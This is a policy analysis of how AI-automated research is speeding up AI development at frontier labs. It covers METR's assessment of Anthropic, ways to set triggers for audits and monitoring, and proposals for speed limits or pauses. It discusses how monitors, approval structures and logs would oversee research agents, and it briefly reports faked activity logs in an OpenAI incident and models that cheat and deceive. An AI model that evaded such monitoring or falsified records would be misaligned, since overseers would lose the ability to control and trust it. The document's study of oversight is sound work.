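As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company previewed Claude Code in February 2025. This share is easy to measure, but it gives a line in a throwaway script the same weight as a line in a new training method. It also can't rise much further, so it will be little help in detecting more acceleration.

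The volume of code has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the increase. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before, all of them suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is also debatable, since many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code as recently as late 2025.

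Asking researchers directly also has problems. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and had found in its own research that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

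Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the whole research process. It uses Epoch AI's scale, on which AI "leads" a task when humans mainly supervise and approve. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

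The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. This is much more informative than counting code, but Claude is rating its own contribution, and a bias in its judgement could affect every category. The result also doesn't translate directly into speed, because the tasks people still lead may be the bottleneck.

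### Agent work per researcher

OpenAI measures agent work in "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of agent runtime. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. That is 24.8 hours of runtime for every eight human hours, spread over many agents working in parallel, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The count includes "subagents" that other agents launch.

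Agent-workdays per researcher rose elevenfold over five months this year, doubling about every six weeks, according to OpenAI figures cited in *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026). Research did not speed up nearly as much, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures like this one. Agent-workdays measure runtime, which is an input to research, so an agent that spends eight hours stuck counts as much as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. The figure would also fall if a faster model did the same job in half the time.

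Success rates are more useful when broken down by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An average over all tasks would hide that failure rate, and waiting for people to do those coding tasks might hold up the rest of the work.

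OpenAI also counts experiments, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown, so this figure does not show how much AI contributed.

### Benchmarks and research efficiency

Some benchmarks test research skills directly. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

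However, Anthropic sets the goal and scoring of that test in advance. In a July review of the evidence on acceleration, METR (2026) noted that most benchmarks of this kind have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. An agent might also do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised methods at a frontier company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

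The most relevant measure for regulators may be research output per unit of compute, meaning how much less compute a company needs to reach a given capability. It distinguishes gains due to better methods from gains due to more compute. In the earlier example, doubling the pace of progress raised a year's gain from ninefold to 81-fold. If compute still triples, efficiency must improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three normal years of efficiency gains in one year.

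Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to become about nine times as productive for efficiency to improve three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. This would explain how a company's staff can feel ten times faster while its models improve only twice as fast.

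Outsiders can rarely calculate research efficiency because companies keep their training methods and compute use secret. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic is the closest any outsider has come to doing so.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

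METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact non-public information. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main public evidence on acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so it could include models the company never released. It then compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

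| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. The result also depends heavily on METR's assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

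METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. The 80% estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

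In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

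### Objections to the assessment

One objection is that part of the apparent acceleration may be a one-time jump. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. METR had considered a one-time jump and found a lasting change more plausible once it included the newest unreleased models. But dprkay's version includes both, so METR's argument does not rule it out. This matters for a company whose threshold is a doubling, because 1.63 times the earlier rate falls short of that.

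A second objection, from Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that the benchmarks favour tasks with answers a computer can check, which are the tasks on which recent training methods improve performance most. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which models tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The models could do the engineering but failed to design good studies or abandon approaches that weren't working.

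METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", so this objection does not contradict it. There is also some evidence of progress on less structured work. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. However, Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, and another Claude model judged the answers. It is still unclear how far the acceleration extends to open-ended research.

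Salvaggio also describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, and notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's share sale. The ties are a reasonable concern, because METR depends on companies for access even though it doesn't take their money. But METR used that access to challenge Anthropic's August estimate.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the conclusion. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let lawmakers see the full report. For now, the public evidence makes a substantial acceleration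 likely, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement about whether it is 1.5 or 2.

### Why fixed review intervals fail

A review schedule that suits one pace of research can quickly become too slow. If progress doubles in speed, a yearly review covers what used to be two years of progress, and a quarterly review covers what used to be six months.

If the pace itself keeps rising, the gap widens. Suppose it starts at double and doubles again every six months. After *t* months, the pace is 2 × 2^(t/6) times the old one. Adding this up over *T* months gives the amount of progress, measured in months at the old pace:

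progress = (12 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1)

Over a year, this comes to 17.3 × 3, or about 52 months of progress at the old pace. The table shows how much progress each review would cover, in the same unit.

| Time between reviews | Pace stays at double | Pace doubles every six months: first review of the year | Pace doubles every six months: last review of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
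| Three months | 6 | 7.2 | 20.3 |
| Six months | 12 | 17.3 | 34.6 |
| One year | 24 | 52 | 52 |

The doubling every six months is an illustration, not a forecast, but some researchers consider larger increases possible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if research continued to yield the returns it has in the past and no other bottleneck emerged. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks, and a quarterly review would cover progress that now takes two and a half years.

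Assessing more often helps only up to a point, because each assessment takes time. At double the old pace, a regulator would need a review every six weeks to keep each one to progress that used to take three months. By the end of the accelerating year, it would need one about every 11 days. METR's assessment took 11 weeks. At double the old pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take about five months.

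This affects the quarterly reports in California and New York and the six-monthly updates in the EU code. The company could still meet every deadline, but each report would describe a research operation that had changed more since the previous report.

### What should trigger a new assessment

The alternative to a fixed schedule is to require a new assessment when something important changes.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail | How a company could game it |
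|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months since the last assessment | Each review covers more progress as the pace rises | Make major changes just after a review |
| Compute | A doubling of the compute used to train and run a model | Misses gains from better methods | Split the work between models |
| Measured capability | A set rise on a benchmark index | Tests go out of date, and results come after the model exists | Choose favourable tests or test a weaker version |
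| Research process | Agents start launching training runs without approval | Many small changes add up, with none large enough to count | Keep a human approver who approves everything |

Time is the easiest trigger to enforce, because a company can't dispute the date. Compute is also fairly easy to check, but a trigger that counts each model separately can mislead. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its newest models, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI was not trying to evade a rule, but a regulator watching only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown even though total computing barely fell. A compute trigger should therefore cover the whole research operation.

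A capability trigger follows the risk most closely, but someone has to define it in advance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could draw effective red lines for automated research. One warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk of an intelligence explosion. Capability tests also miss the effects of giving an unchanged model more access or running thousands more copies of it.

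A trigger based on the research process would catch those changes. For example, a company might have to reassess whenever the share of its research led by AI had risen by ten percentage points. Anthropic's share went from less than 1% to 26% between February and August, so it would have needed two extra assessments. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures would trigger limits, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Because the company classifies the tasks, it could avoid an assessment by dividing an AI-led project into small pieces and rating each as a collaboration. An outsider would therefore need to check a sample of the ratings.

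A good rule would probably require an assessment as soon as any one of the triggers was met. The most useful process triggers are specific permissions, because system records can show when an agent was first able to start a training run or change a safety test. A time limit should remain as a backstop, in case the company misses or hides a change that meets one of the other triggers.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

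An auditor needs more than published figures to check whether the company has met a trigger. To measure the pace of development, it needs scores for unreleased models, the dates when staff began using them, and records of training compute. To work out the cause of any acceleration, it also needs to know how the company divides research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report this division. They also want auditors to see how a company decides to expand internal use, how it supervises AI in important research decisions, and what incidents have occurred.

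Auditors should test the supervision as well as read about it. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to IT之家. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. The low block rate could mean the agents behave well or the monitor misses most problems. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposed test called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the usual monitoring catches it.

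Existing audit standards cover little of this. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, but its auditors check only that management processes exist. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed auditing whether a company's staff understand the research their AI systems produce. They reason that a human can supervise and approve a task that AI "leads" without understanding the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that the volume of code had risen while human reviewers commented less per line.

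An audit would work like the oral defence of a thesis. An independent auditor would select a meaningful piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without using AI. Together, they would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and be familiar with the main findings. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

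A team that fails would have to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force it to roll back affected releases. Teams could appeal.

Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread problem without slowing every project. If staff did not understand 10% of a company's research contributions, an audit of 20 contributions chosen at random would have an 88% chance of including at least one they did not understand (1 − 0.9^20). Staff might prepare for the questions, but that would often mean learning how the contributions work, which is part of the audit's aim.

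Unlike measures of automation, the proposal gives regulators a clear result with a consequence attached, but it doesn't measure speed or danger. A team could fully understand a change that doubled the pace of research or made a model much better at hacking. Comprehension audits would therefore work best alongside a capability or process trigger. They would also slow research if understanding the work took longer than producing it, and companies in a close race would have a strong reason to resist that delay.

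### Access and staffing

METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, and no US law in force gives an auditor the right to the same access elsewhere. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that AI leads. This could solve the problem of slow, occasional reviews if Anthropic cannot prevent the evaluators from reporting what they find.

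Auditors also need records that the AI systems cannot alter, especially after the faked activity logs in OpenAI's July incident. Ginns and colleagues propose using infrastructure separate from the model to record every action, and keeping a copy of the records outside the company.

Finding the auditors may be harder. METR's exercise took two and a half people eleven weeks at one company. Repeating it every quarter at ten developers would take about 25 people working almost continuously, two-thirds the size of the EU AI Office's whole AI safety team, and METR examined only acceleration. The work requires people who understand frontier training well enough to question the staff doing it, and those are the people AI companies most want to hire. Transformer, the news site that published the proposal by Ginns and colleagues, reported in November that independent AI auditors already struggle to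 recruit.

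## From reporting to a pause: rules proposed for automated research

No law in force limits the pace of automated AI research. In the second half of 2026, AI company employees, chief executives, national leaders and campaigners asked for ways to control it. Their proposals range from publishing more information to halting the research.

### Who has asked for what

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society may need the option to gain time, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence,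 added that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, though not for a halt to training. Under his plan, each company would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day.

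National leaders followed on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, not including the United States or China. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and perhaps an international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they do not mention self-improvement.

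The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued by the campaign groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The Future of Life Institute signed it and, in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), also called for immediate limits, investment in technology to verify a future deal between China and the United States, and no liability shield for AI companies.

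The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who must comply | What triggers it | What stops | Who verifies | What ends it |
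|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Frontier companies | Automating AI research | Nothing | Government testers and outside auditors | No end date |
| Redirection | Frontier companies | Research activity above a risk threshold | Some spending on that activity | Undecided | Undecided |
| Approval by risk tier | Developers and their research agents | A step that is hard to reverse, including creating a successor | That step | Two AI monitors and an outside panel | Human sign-off |
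| Speed limit | Frontier companies | A new frontier model | Using it to improve the next one | Embedded evaluators | A fixed period, such as 60 to 90 days |
| Limit until safe | Frontier companies | A common threshold for self-improvement | Research past the threshold | An independent authority and auditors | Proof of safety, not yet defined |
| Pause | Every leading developer, in all major countries | An international agreement | The training or research it names | An international system that does not yet exist | Conditions in the agreement |

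### Disclosure and redirection

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, examined the claims in the employees' statement and proposed 23 measures, none of which would slow research now. Under the proposals, Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Congress would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and let the center advise senior officials directly. The institute chose measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be fairly harmless.

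It also proposes a form of pacing that would start only if companies automated much more of their research and serious risks followed. The government would set thresholds in advance for the most dangerous research activities. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making further automation safer. Even with this pacing, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

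This is a sensible way to limit what is lost by slowing down, but it is more an outline than a rule. The institute leaves open which activities to cover, whether to define them by speed or subject, and how much the government should influence where the resources go. Incentives might also be weak, because a company that expects automated research to put it permanently ahead would need a very large reward to do something else.

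A more market-based option is private verification. Hyperdimensional argues that independent organisations should check whether companies keep their own safety promises, as accountants check financial statements. Insurers could make this a condition of cover, so it might not require a new law. Hyperdimensional acknowledges that the industry could capture its verifiers, or that the checks could become a formality.

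### Approval by risk tier

Ginns and colleagues, writing about a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would let routine automated research run at full speed but require permission for steps that are hard to undo. Before a project begins, human researchers would sort its expected actions into risk tiers. An agent would need a written case and human approval to change the training process for the next model or the tests used to evaluate it. A human would always have to sign off on creating or promoting a successor model.

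The proposal divides power among several institutions. The developer's own monitoring model would check every action. A second monitor, from a different AI company, would have to approve any non-routine action and would report to an external review panel. The panel would report to a new government body and could bypass the developer's board. Either monitor could freeze the research immediately, but only a human on the external panel could restart it.

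This is much stronger than a rule a company applies to itself, because the company's executives could not lift a freeze to meet a deadline. It is also demanding, since companies would have to let a competitor's model monitor their most valuable research. The paper acknowledges that companies would have to be either willing or legally required to do this.

They tested the structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems had already shown in experiments. It stopped three of the incidents before they took effect. The test is useful as a design exercise, but it gives little evidence of how often the structure would work in practice, because the researchers chose the incidents and judged the results themselves.

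The human signature may be the weakest part. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) doubts that people could push back when a very capable AI system argues that its successor is safe. He compares them to judges deciding bail, who may be reluctant to go against an opaque "high-risk" label. A comprehension audit like the one Bodkin and colleagues proposed would help show whether the people who sign understand what they are approving.

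### Speed limits

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

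A fixed wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. If each model helps build the next and building takes ten weeks, the loop can run about five times a year without a wait. If automation cuts the building time to one week, it can run 52 times.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 5.2 loops a year | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
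| One week | 52 loops a year | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The proposed legal wait of 90 days would limit the loop to about four runs a year, however good the models became. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The legal wait could therefore prevent the most extreme scenarios, while the voluntary one would still allow a great deal of acceleration.

The wait would not limit how much a model improves in each loop. Companies might also avoid the wait by repeatedly updating an existing model, which Chan and colleagues mention as a way around long training runs. The law would need to specify how large an update makes a model "new".

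Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities can rise within a given period. Such a limit would cover updates as well as new models, but a regulator would have to measure capability precisely enough to enforce it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide for a cap that might carry fines. A regulator could enforce a waiting period more easily, because it would need only a date and a record of what the model did.

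The campaigners' limit would be stricter because it has no fixed end. Governments would turn the companies' own thresholds into a common one, and an independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems were safe, including those they use internally. The statement does not specify the threshold or what evidence would lift the limit, so a developer might reasonably fear that no evidence would be enough.

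American politics makes all of these limits uncertain. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### A pause

A full pause would stop specified training or research at every leading developer until they met agreed conditions. Nobody has the legal power to order this. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would cover only particular models in the United States, and only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

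Ginns and colleagues call a moratorium the obvious response but reject it as a plan, because it would need a system of verification and agreement from every leading developer in every major jurisdiction. They see no sign of such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

He also thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. Models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Today's models can cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, which gives researchers much more to study. That argument supports a long delay as well as a short one, so his case against a pause depends mainly on foreign competition and lost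 benefits.

A narrower pause may be more practical. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data centre operators and AI companies on ways to pause specific research workloads. A government could then stop a runaway experiment without shutting down a hospital's chatbot. The Institute for Progress warns that if governments do not prepare, a crisis could lead to blunter measures, such as a ban on AI data centres, which would also block work on safety.

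### Defining the trigger

Every proposal stricter than disclosure has to separate dangerous self-improvement from ordinary development. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks where ordinary AI development ends and self-improvement begins, and which setups need stronger safeguards. These questions have no settled answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has started a project on the problem. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

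A loose definition of automated research would cover every developer today, while a strict one would miss much of the speed-up in AI development. The hardest case is in between, where AI does all the work but a human must approve each change. This differs little from full self-improvement if the human approves everything, even though the approval step makes it look safe.

The Chinese column on Huxiu described earlier defines complete self-improvement strictly. The AI must find its own weaknesses, propose and make changes, get an independent evaluation, and need less human help each round. As of July, no public case had met this definition. A rule that took effect only after such a case appeared might come too late, since the last step could quickly follow the others.

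Conitzer saw a similar disagreement at an event in October 2026 organised by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit. His working group tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others produced a long one, ranging from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human interests. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because some expected a stronger version of today's AI, while others expected systems whose reasoning people could not follow at all.

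Regulators could avoid part of this argument by using recorded events as triggers, such as the agent permissions discussed in the previous section. These triggers would cover some harmless work, but inspectors could check them without deciding whether the company had achieved "true" recursive self-improvement.

### The case against slowing down

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, Chinese companies could develop the same dangerous technology under a government that Americans trust less. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so a long American pause could use up much of the lead. Amodei proposes slowing down within that lead while keeping export controls on chips, and the Institute for Progress also wants tighter controls to buy time. A short delay is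 therefore easier to defend than an open-ended one. The export controls also create a tension, because the same governments would be asking China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to hardware.

**Loss of benefits.** Faster AI research could bring new medicines and economic growth sooner, so people might die because of a delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This loss is real, but its size depends on what the rule stops. A limit on using new models for AI research would still let scientists use them to study diseases, and might give those scientists more computing power. A ban on training would cause a greater loss, because medical researchers would also go without the better models.

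**Concentration of power.** Critics of the industry doubt that its leaders should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed slowing down. A common limit could protect whichever company is ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours, but also that unrestrained automation could let one company or state overpower everyone meant to keep it in check. The objection is therefore stronger against secret or discretionary limits than against a public rule with an independent authority and a right of appeal.

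The evidence for a runaway loop is weak. Automation might only keep progress going at its present rate, because new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe a measure that compares the growth of AI research labour after full automation with this growing difficulty. Progress speeds up if the value is above 1 and slows if it is below. A study they cite estimated values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but it relied on limited data and simplified models. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of frontier training runs, the available data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle this.

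The Institute for Progress adds that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own did. METR's later assessment suggests that a real acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a doubling falls far short of an intelligence explosion. This supports rules that impose little burden if the loop fades more than it supports doing nothing, since rules and inspection methods take time to prepare and a fast loop would leave very little time.

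### Verifying that a data centre is not running banned work

Inspectors would need to know where the relevant chips are, what each group of chips is doing, and whether anyone has falsified the records. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power, but their work is much easier to disguise because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run research agents. A customer's agent that writes software may look almost the same from outside as an internal agent that writes training code. Reading the code would resolve some cases, but it would expose the company's most valuable secrets.

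A limit on giant training runs is much easier to verify than a ban on automated research, because even small violations of the ban could matter. Suppose inspectors could account for 98% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Under the earlier assumptions about training compute, the other 2,000 chips could produce about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in four weeks. In ten weeks they could train the distilled student model from the earlier example, which needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP. They could also run many small experiments.

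The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to build the missing technology together. Its plan includes hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify everything it does. The centre would be the first of its kind, which suggests the technology still has far to go. The institute also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' cooperation.

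The problem is easier inside a company that cooperates. Embedded evaluators could interview staff and compare computing records with research plans, and the tamper-evident log that Ginns and colleagues propose would record what the agents did. Neither method would reveal a secret data centre. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, according to Amodei, but a hotline depends on each side choosing to report.

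### Whether to start when a rival may start

According to Martin, the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead but all would be better off if everyone held back. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, shows that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma only under certain assumptions.

In his model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each start brings the player who makes it a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. If the damage adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's first.

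| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| **A holds back** | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − *r*, so A starts if *r* is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is above one half. The situation is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between one half and 1. If *r* is below one half, both players gain even if both start, and if *r* is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player with no rival.

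Conitzer also considers a case where a second attempt at self-improvement adds no damage, perhaps because self-improvement either always causes a disaster or never does. If both players start, each then gets 1 − *r*.

| Expected damage | If the damage adds up | If a second start adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| *r* = 3/4 | Both start and both lose: a prisoner's dilemma | Both start and both gain |
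| *r* = 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The bottom right-hand case resembles an argument companies often make. If a rival is going to start anyway, holding back won't change whether the disaster happens, so a company may as well collect the benefits. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Yet neither would light a candle if they trusted the other not to, and it would be strange if both ended up doing so.

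In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. Reliable evidence about the rival may be enough in the flammable house, where each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Much of the public argument about a slowdown is a disagreement about which case applies, which depends on the size of a risk that nobody can yet estimate well.

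The model leaves out the penalty for falling behind, which matters a lot between the United States and China. Suppose *r* is 3/2 and damage adds up, but a player who holds back while the other starts loses an extra 1. That player would get −2.5, compared with −2 for starting too. A player who feared that the rival would start would then do better by starting as well, even though both would prefer that neither did. Anything that reduces the penalty for falling behind would therefore make restraint easier.

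### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could easily look like one, even if the motive is safety. Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them.

Six days later, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

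*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that coordination would need a waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and none of the statements set a common pace. A private deal with dates and limits would be much riskier for the companies.

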